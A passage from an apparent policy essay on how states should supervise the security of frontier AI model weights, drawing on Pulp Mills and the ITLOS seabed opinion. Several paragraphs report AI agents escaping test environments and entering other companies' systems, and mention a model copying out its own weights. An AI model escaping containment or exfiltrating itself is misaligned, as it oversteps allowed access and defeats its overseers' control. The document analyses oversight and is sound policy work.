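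These rules cannot remove the auditor's interest in being hired again. There are so few frontier developers that losing one client could cost a specialist auditor much of its income. Outsiders would also struggle to spot a lenient audit, because auditors have to keep the details of weight security confidential. SB 813 lets auditors redact these details from the documents they file, but requires them to explain each redaction as far as they safely can and to keep the original for five years. State inspections would be a further check.

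A rebuttable presumption of due care looks like the best compromise for model weights. It rewards a developer for reaching the certified level but lets a victim show that the developer ignored a danger the certificate did not cover. The presumption should lapse quickly if a new attack defeats one of the listed controls, and it should not cover attacks the auditor never considered.

### A theft through the backup software

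Suppose an auditor certifies in January that a developer meets SL3. The auditor tests staff logins, the approvals needed to open the weights, and the main network, but not the company that supplies the developer's backup software. In May a criminal gang breaks into the supplier and hides malicious code in an update. The developer's backup system installs the update, and over several weeks the gang steals the weights of a dangerous model. The gang uses the model to shut down a foreign hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer.

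The developer cannot say that the thieves were beyond SL3, the level it claimed, because RAND's 2024 report (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues) defines SL3 with crime syndicates in mind. But a single theft does not prove that the developer fell short of SL3.

Much depends on what the developer knew. In one version of the case, a security engineer warned in March that the supplier could install updates without review. Blocking unreviewed updates would have cost $200,000. In the other version, nobody at the developer had any reason to suspect the supplier.

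| Effect of the certificate | The engineer had warned | Nobody had reason to suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care | The hospital probably wins | Uncertain; the certificate helps the developer somewhat |
| Rebuttable presumption | The hospital wins if it can obtain the warning | The developer probably wins |
| Affirmative defence | Depends on what the standard required for suppliers | Depends on what the standard required for suppliers |
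| Immunity | The developer wins | The developer wins |

If the certificate is only evidence, the outcome depends mostly on the warning. With $20 billion of possible harm, a $200,000 fix was worth its cost even if it lowered the chance of theft by only a tenth of a percentage point, which would avert $20 million of expected harm. The certificate shows that the developer was careful about logins, which is irrelevant to whether it should have made the fix.

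A presumption makes the engineer's message even more important, because the hospital has almost no other evidence of carelessness. The court would therefore need the power to order the developer to hand over its internal records. European legislators would also have to decide whether they wanted a presumption at all, since under the GDPR, as the Court of Justice interpreted it in C-340/21, the organisation must prove that its security was appropriate.

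With an affirmative defence, the parties would argue about what the standard required rather than whether the developer took care. If the standard required developers to review suppliers' updates, the certificate would not help, because the auditor never checked for those reviews. The developer would have to prove from its own records that it had done them, and the engineer's message suggests that it couldn't. If the standard did not mention suppliers, the developer would win, even though it had known about the weakness for two months.

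Immunity protects the developer in both versions. An exception for fraud would not help the hospital, because the engineer's warning came after the audit and the developer had hidden nothing from the auditor. A legislature could fix this by withdrawing immunity from developers who fail to report serious new weaknesses to the auditor.

The developer's government would then have its own problem, because it would have left a foreign hospital with no claim against the company most able to prevent the theft. ITLOS's Chamber included ensuring access to prompt and adequate compensation among a sponsoring state's direct obligations, though the underlying treaty rule covers only marine pollution. A government that wants to limit developers' liability for stolen weights could avoid much of this problem by capping damages instead of abolishing them. The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 does this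 for nuclear accidents, setting the cap at the most insurance the industry can obtain. Kierans and colleagues point out that victims are paid quickly up to that amount, but that the cap does not limit the harm itself.

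## What must a state do after it has made the rules?

International courts expect a state to supervise companies as well as legislate for them. If a government passed a good licensing law for frontier developers, with a suitable security level for each model, but never checked whether anyone followed it, the courts would probably not accept that as due diligence.

### Paragraph 197

In paragraph 197 of *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice said that Argentina and Uruguay each had to adopt appropriate rules and measures to prevent pollution of their river. Each also had to exercise "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement" and administrative control over public and private operators, for example by monitoring them.

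A state can fail at any of these points. Suppose the law ought to require a second person's approval before an employee can access the weights of a dangerous model. If a government never adopts this requirement, it lacks an appropriate rule. If it adopts the requirement, learns that a developer has switched the approval off and does nothing, it lacks vigilance. If it would have acted but never checked whether the developer complied, it has exercised no control over the developer. The last failure may be the most likely one with weights, because the public would see no sign that the approval step was missing.

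The reference to public operators could also matter. Nevo wants the American government to own the data centres built for SL5. A government that owned them would have to supervise its own sites as well as those of private developers.

A state must also keep up its supervision. In paragraph 205, on environmental impact assessments, the court calls for continuous monitoring of a project's effects once it is running and, where necessary, for the rest of its life. The court found that Uruguay had not breached its duty to prevent pollution, but held that Uruguay must still keep monitoring the mill.

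For weights, the equivalent period would start when training has produced something worth stealing and end when the developer publishes the weights or deletes the last copy. The government would have to monitor the defences as well as the effects, because the first visible effect of a theft may be an attack on a hospital.

### Why a contract is not enough

ITLOS's Chamber discussed supervision in its answer to the third question, about the measures a state must take when it sponsors a seabed miner. The Chamber said that laws alone "may not provide a complete answer", so the state may also need administrative measures, which "may include" ways of actively supervising the miner. This is weaker than paragraph 197, because the Chamber offered active supervision as an option.

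The Chamber was firmer about other points. The state should keep its measures in force for as long as the miner's contract lasts and review them so that they meet current standards. It must also make the miner's obligations enforceable. It can choose its own measures, but it has to act reasonably and in good faith.

The Chamber also held that a state cannot meet its duty just by signing an agreement with the miner, because the Law of the Sea Convention requires laws, regulations and administrative measures. Only the miner could rely on the agreement against the state, and outsiders would struggle to verify that the state had met its obligations, since nobody has to publish it.

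The argument from the Convention's wording applies only to seabed mining, but the other two arguments also apply to AI. If a government and a developer agreed privately on how to guard the weights, other countries could not enforce the agreement or find out whether it was adequate.

### Thirteen milligrams

Uruguay's pulp mill started up in November 2007. On 9 January 2008, its wastewater contained 13 milligrams per litre of AOX, a measure of chlorinated compounds, against a limit of 6. The International Court of Justice declined to find a breach because it had no convincing evidence that this was more than an isolated episode (paragraph 228). It also noted that the mill's permit allowed AOX levels to be averaged over a year.

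Averaging makes sense for a pollutant that a large river dilutes. If the mill had discharged 3 milligrams per litre (an invented figure) on all the other days of the year, its average for the year would have been 3.03.

Judging compliance by a yearly average makes no sense for weights. RAND gives the example of a limit of 100 kilobytes a second on outgoing data. If that limit failed for one afternoon and a thief took a terabyte, and no other data left all year, the average would be about 32 kilobytes a second. That is less than a third of the limit, even though the model was stolen.

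The court's tolerance of an isolated episode applies better here, because the court was judging Uruguay, not the mill. Even a careful government cannot prevent every lapse by a company. A theft on the one night a developer's alarm fails does not show that the government supervised the developer badly.

But the court could call the episode isolated only because it had a lot of data. Uruguay's environmental agency tested the river at 16 sites, independently of the mill, and had started more than a year before the mill opened. A government that never inspects its developers would hear of very few lapses, so each would look isolated. A court should therefore be slow to assume that a lapse was isolated if the government kept no records that could have shown otherwise.

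Argentina could also collect its own evidence. It complained that Uruguay had much better access to the facts, but the court disagreed, partly because Argentina had produced so much data itself. Its scientists had taken samples at ten sites. A foreign government cannot test a developer's network in the same way without breaking into it. The court said it expects a state to co-operate by providing the evidence it holds, but a government may refuse to hand over details of its developers' defences.

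A theft of model weights can't be undone, which is a reason for stricter supervision. In paragraph 185, the court quoted its earlier statement that vigilance and prevention are necessary because environmental damage is often irreversible and compensation has limits. A government should therefore treat a failed control as serious even when nobody has exploited it. If two-person approval fails for three days and the regulator orders a repair, checks whether any data got out and fines the developer, the government has probably been diligent. If the same control fails three times in a year and the regulator only writes letters, the problem looks much more enduring.

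### What would a regulator actually do?

The table is one way to turn the courts' general language into tasks for an AI regulator. Neither court listed specific tasks, and a data centre needs different supervision from a pulp mill.

| Task | What it would involve for weights | Closest basis in the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Know who holds what | A confidential register of dangerous models, including unreleased ones, and of every site with a copy | Monitoring of operators (*Pulp Mills*, paragraph 197) |
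| Inspect | Unannounced visits to compare the working controls with the licence | Active supervision (seabed opinion, paragraph 218) |
| Test by attack | Outside experts who try to steal a dummy file as large as the weights | None directly; the nearest equivalent is sampling the wastewater |
| Collect incident reports | Prompt notice of break-ins, failed controls and near misses | Monitoring of operators (*Pulp Mills*, paragraph 197) |
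| Punish | Fines, or suspension of the licence | Penalties for non-compliance (seabed opinion, paragraph 234) |
| Tighten its orders | A higher security level when the model or its likely attackers become more capable | Review of measures (seabed opinion, paragraph 222) |

The register is the most basic of these, because a regulator cannot inspect a model it does not know exists. It must also cover unreleased models, since their weights can be stolen before release.

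Attack tests are the best check on whether the controls work together. Testers can take the dummy file to show that they could have stolen the weights, so the real weights never have to move. Reports of near misses matter because successful thieves will try to leave no trace, so a failed attempt may be the regulator's only warning.

The regulator also needs the power to change its orders quickly. If it reviewed licences only once a year, a developer could train and release a much more dangerous model under security terms that the regulator wrote for the previous one.

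### Brussels asks questions

The European Union has gone furthest towards this kind of supervision. The European Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026, within a month of gaining its enforcement powers.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests from the Commission. One set went to more than 30 companies and concerned training data and copyright. The other concerned safety and security, including how developers protect their models against "physical, human and AI-related risks". These risks presumably include an intruder in a data centre or a bribed engineer.

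It is not entirely clear how much pressure the requests put on developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq describes information requests as legally binding, but adds that for some AI systems nobody has to answer a simple one, though a misleading answer can lead to a fine. All the companies answered, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, and the Commission was still analysing the replies in November.

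On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from tests and entered other companies' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked a full picture. The Commission had sometimes learned of incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

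Virkkunen also said that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. These incidents show the weakness of relying on reports, although they were not thefts of weights. A developer can report only what it has noticed, and a spy is probably harder to notice than a runaway agent.

Several campaign groups made a broader version of this point in an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They argue that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify those claims. Although the groups want stricter enforcement in general, they are right about this, because a questionnaire can reveal that a developer has no alarm but not that its alarm doesn't work.

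Fines deter less if nobody checks whether developers comply. A developer with inadequate safeguards can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If that company saved €250 million a year by leaving out a protection, the expected fine would exceed the saving only if the regulator had more than about a 42% chance of catching it each year, even if it always imposed the maximum. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would make little difference to such a company unless the state could prove many violations.

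The AI Act may also not cover models at the stage when protecting their weights matters most. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so legal experts doubt that it covers the summer's incidents. A Commission official said the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. Zhang Ying (2026), writing for *Internet Law Review*, calls the exemption a structural gap.

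How this disagreement is resolved could determine whether the EU has any say over an unreleased model. The official's argument might apply to a stolen model once someone used it against European companies, but by then the regulator could no longer prevent the theft. The Commission's Code of Practice includes measures for unreleased weights, but it is voluntary.

Even a better-drafted law would not let the EU inspect every leading developer. Many of them are American, and the EU cannot send inspectors into a data centre in Texas without American consent. It can keep a badly guarded model off the European market, but that does not make the weights any harder to steal. The main duty to supervise these developers therefore falls on the United States.

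### The White House Accord

The American federal government has relied mostly on agreement with the companies. In September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) lists its commitments: strong internal controls, internal teams to run them, independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee those teams. Trump called the accord morally binding. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

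The Accord now has deadlines. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

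These dates make the Accord easier to check, since a company will either have hired an auditor by New Year or not. However, the controls the White House described are meant to stop models from entering systems in unexpected ways. They might help against a model that tries to copy out its own weights, but a company could apparently adopt all of them and still protect its weights poorly against a human thief.

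The Accord also has the weaknesses that ITLOS's Chamber found in sponsorship agreements. A further weakness is that it is voluntary, so even the government cannot enforce it. If the United States had nothing else, it would lack both an appropriate rule and administrative control in the sense of paragraph 197. The December meeting helps somewhat, since officials are at least following up.

Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) argues that voluntary commitments like these can gradually shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If so, the Accord may matter more in a negligence suit against a developer than as evidence of the government's own diligence.

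Outsiders also cannot easily judge what else the federal government does. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that smaller developers were unhappy that the rules were secret. The government may have good security reasons for keeping them secret, but a foreign government cannot give the United States credit for rules it has not seen.

### Illinois and the outside evaluators

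International law treats a federation as a single state, so the laws of California and Illinois count towards what the United States has done. Illinois has gone further than the Accord. According to Zhang, its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act covers the development of models as well as their release, and provides for annual third-party audits, which are due to start in 2028.

Until then, developers could train several generations of models without such an audit. An annual audit is also more likely to find a protection that has been missing for months than one that failed for a week. Even so, a legally required audit is much closer to administrative control than one a company can cancel.

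Congress could still remove these audits. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to the machine-written summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The proposal had not become law when AGORA collected the text in July. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which probably makes it harder to pass.

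The River Uruguay treaty expressly forbade both countries from lowering their technical requirements or penalties for water pollution. No treaty appears to forbid states from weakening their security rules for model weights. But if Congress ended the Illinois audits without replacing them, a court assessing whether the United States had exercised due diligence would have good reason to ask why.

Developers have also offered access voluntarily. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators within the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Evaluators who are there all year might notice a failed control that an annual auditor would miss. They will be more useful if they may examine the security of the weights as well as the models' behaviour, and if they can report what they find to the government. A licence could require developers to allow both, and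 could bar them from removing evaluators for being inconvenient.

### Too few inspectors

A regulator with a small staff will miss most short lapses. If a control fails for 30 days and inspectors visit at four random times during the year, the chance that at least one visit falls within those 30 days is 1 − (335/365)^4, or about 29%. With 12 visits it is about 64%. Tripling the visits would be expensive, because developers and intelligence agencies also want to hire the people who could judge an SL4 system.

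A regulator can do some of the work without an inspector on site. Automatic records of who opened the weights and how much data left the machines can cover every day of the year, provided the developer cannot secretly edit them. Staff are another cheap source of information. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has launched a tool for whistleblowers. If an engineer warned that a supplier could install software without review, and nothing changed, the engineer could use a tool like that to tell a regulator.

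### Can inspection make theft easier?

Inspectors need access to developers' buildings, and some will need to see how the defences work. Each inspector is one more person a foreign intelligence agency could bribe or blackmail. A regulator that kept every developer's security plans in one office would be an even better target, because a single break-in would expose all the plans.

The regulator can reduce the risk that inspection adds by reading the plans at the developer's site and taking away only its conclusions. Inspectors do not need the weights themselves, and the developer can require two people to be present whenever inspectors go near the machines that hold the weights. With these precautions, inspection is probably worth the added risk for most developers. This is less clear for an SL5 site with very few people inside. There, a few government inspectors who stay for years may be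 safer than a new audit firm each year.

Secrecy also makes it hard for other countries to know whether the supervision is real. A government could publish its rules, the number of inspections and attack tests it carried out, and the penalties it imposed, without describing specific weaknesses. This would show that the government was checking, though it would not prove that the weights were safe.

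### States that cannot supervise alone

Even rich governments fall behind on simpler tasks. Sixteen EU countries missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that enforce the AI Act, according to a Politico report that the Russian news site 72news.ru summarised in November 2026. Six, including Austria and Belgium, had still not chosen one. The delay matters less for model weights, because the AI Office in Brussels supervises the developers of general-purpose models, but it suggests that many governments would struggle to build a specialist inspectorate of their own.

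Argentina and Uruguay shared some of this work through their river commission, and the International Court of Justice held that both had to let the commission monitor the water continuously. Countries that host data centres but have few security experts could similarly set up a joint inspectorate. The open letter that Uuk summarises asks the EU to support a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. However, a body with members from rival states would be a poor choice for visiting the most sensitive sites.

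A smaller group of allies could start sooner. A country that rents out data centres could require any developer that stores dangerous weights there to admit inspectors from the developer's home country. The host would still have to act on the inspectors' findings itself, because the home country's officials have no power to close a building in the host country.
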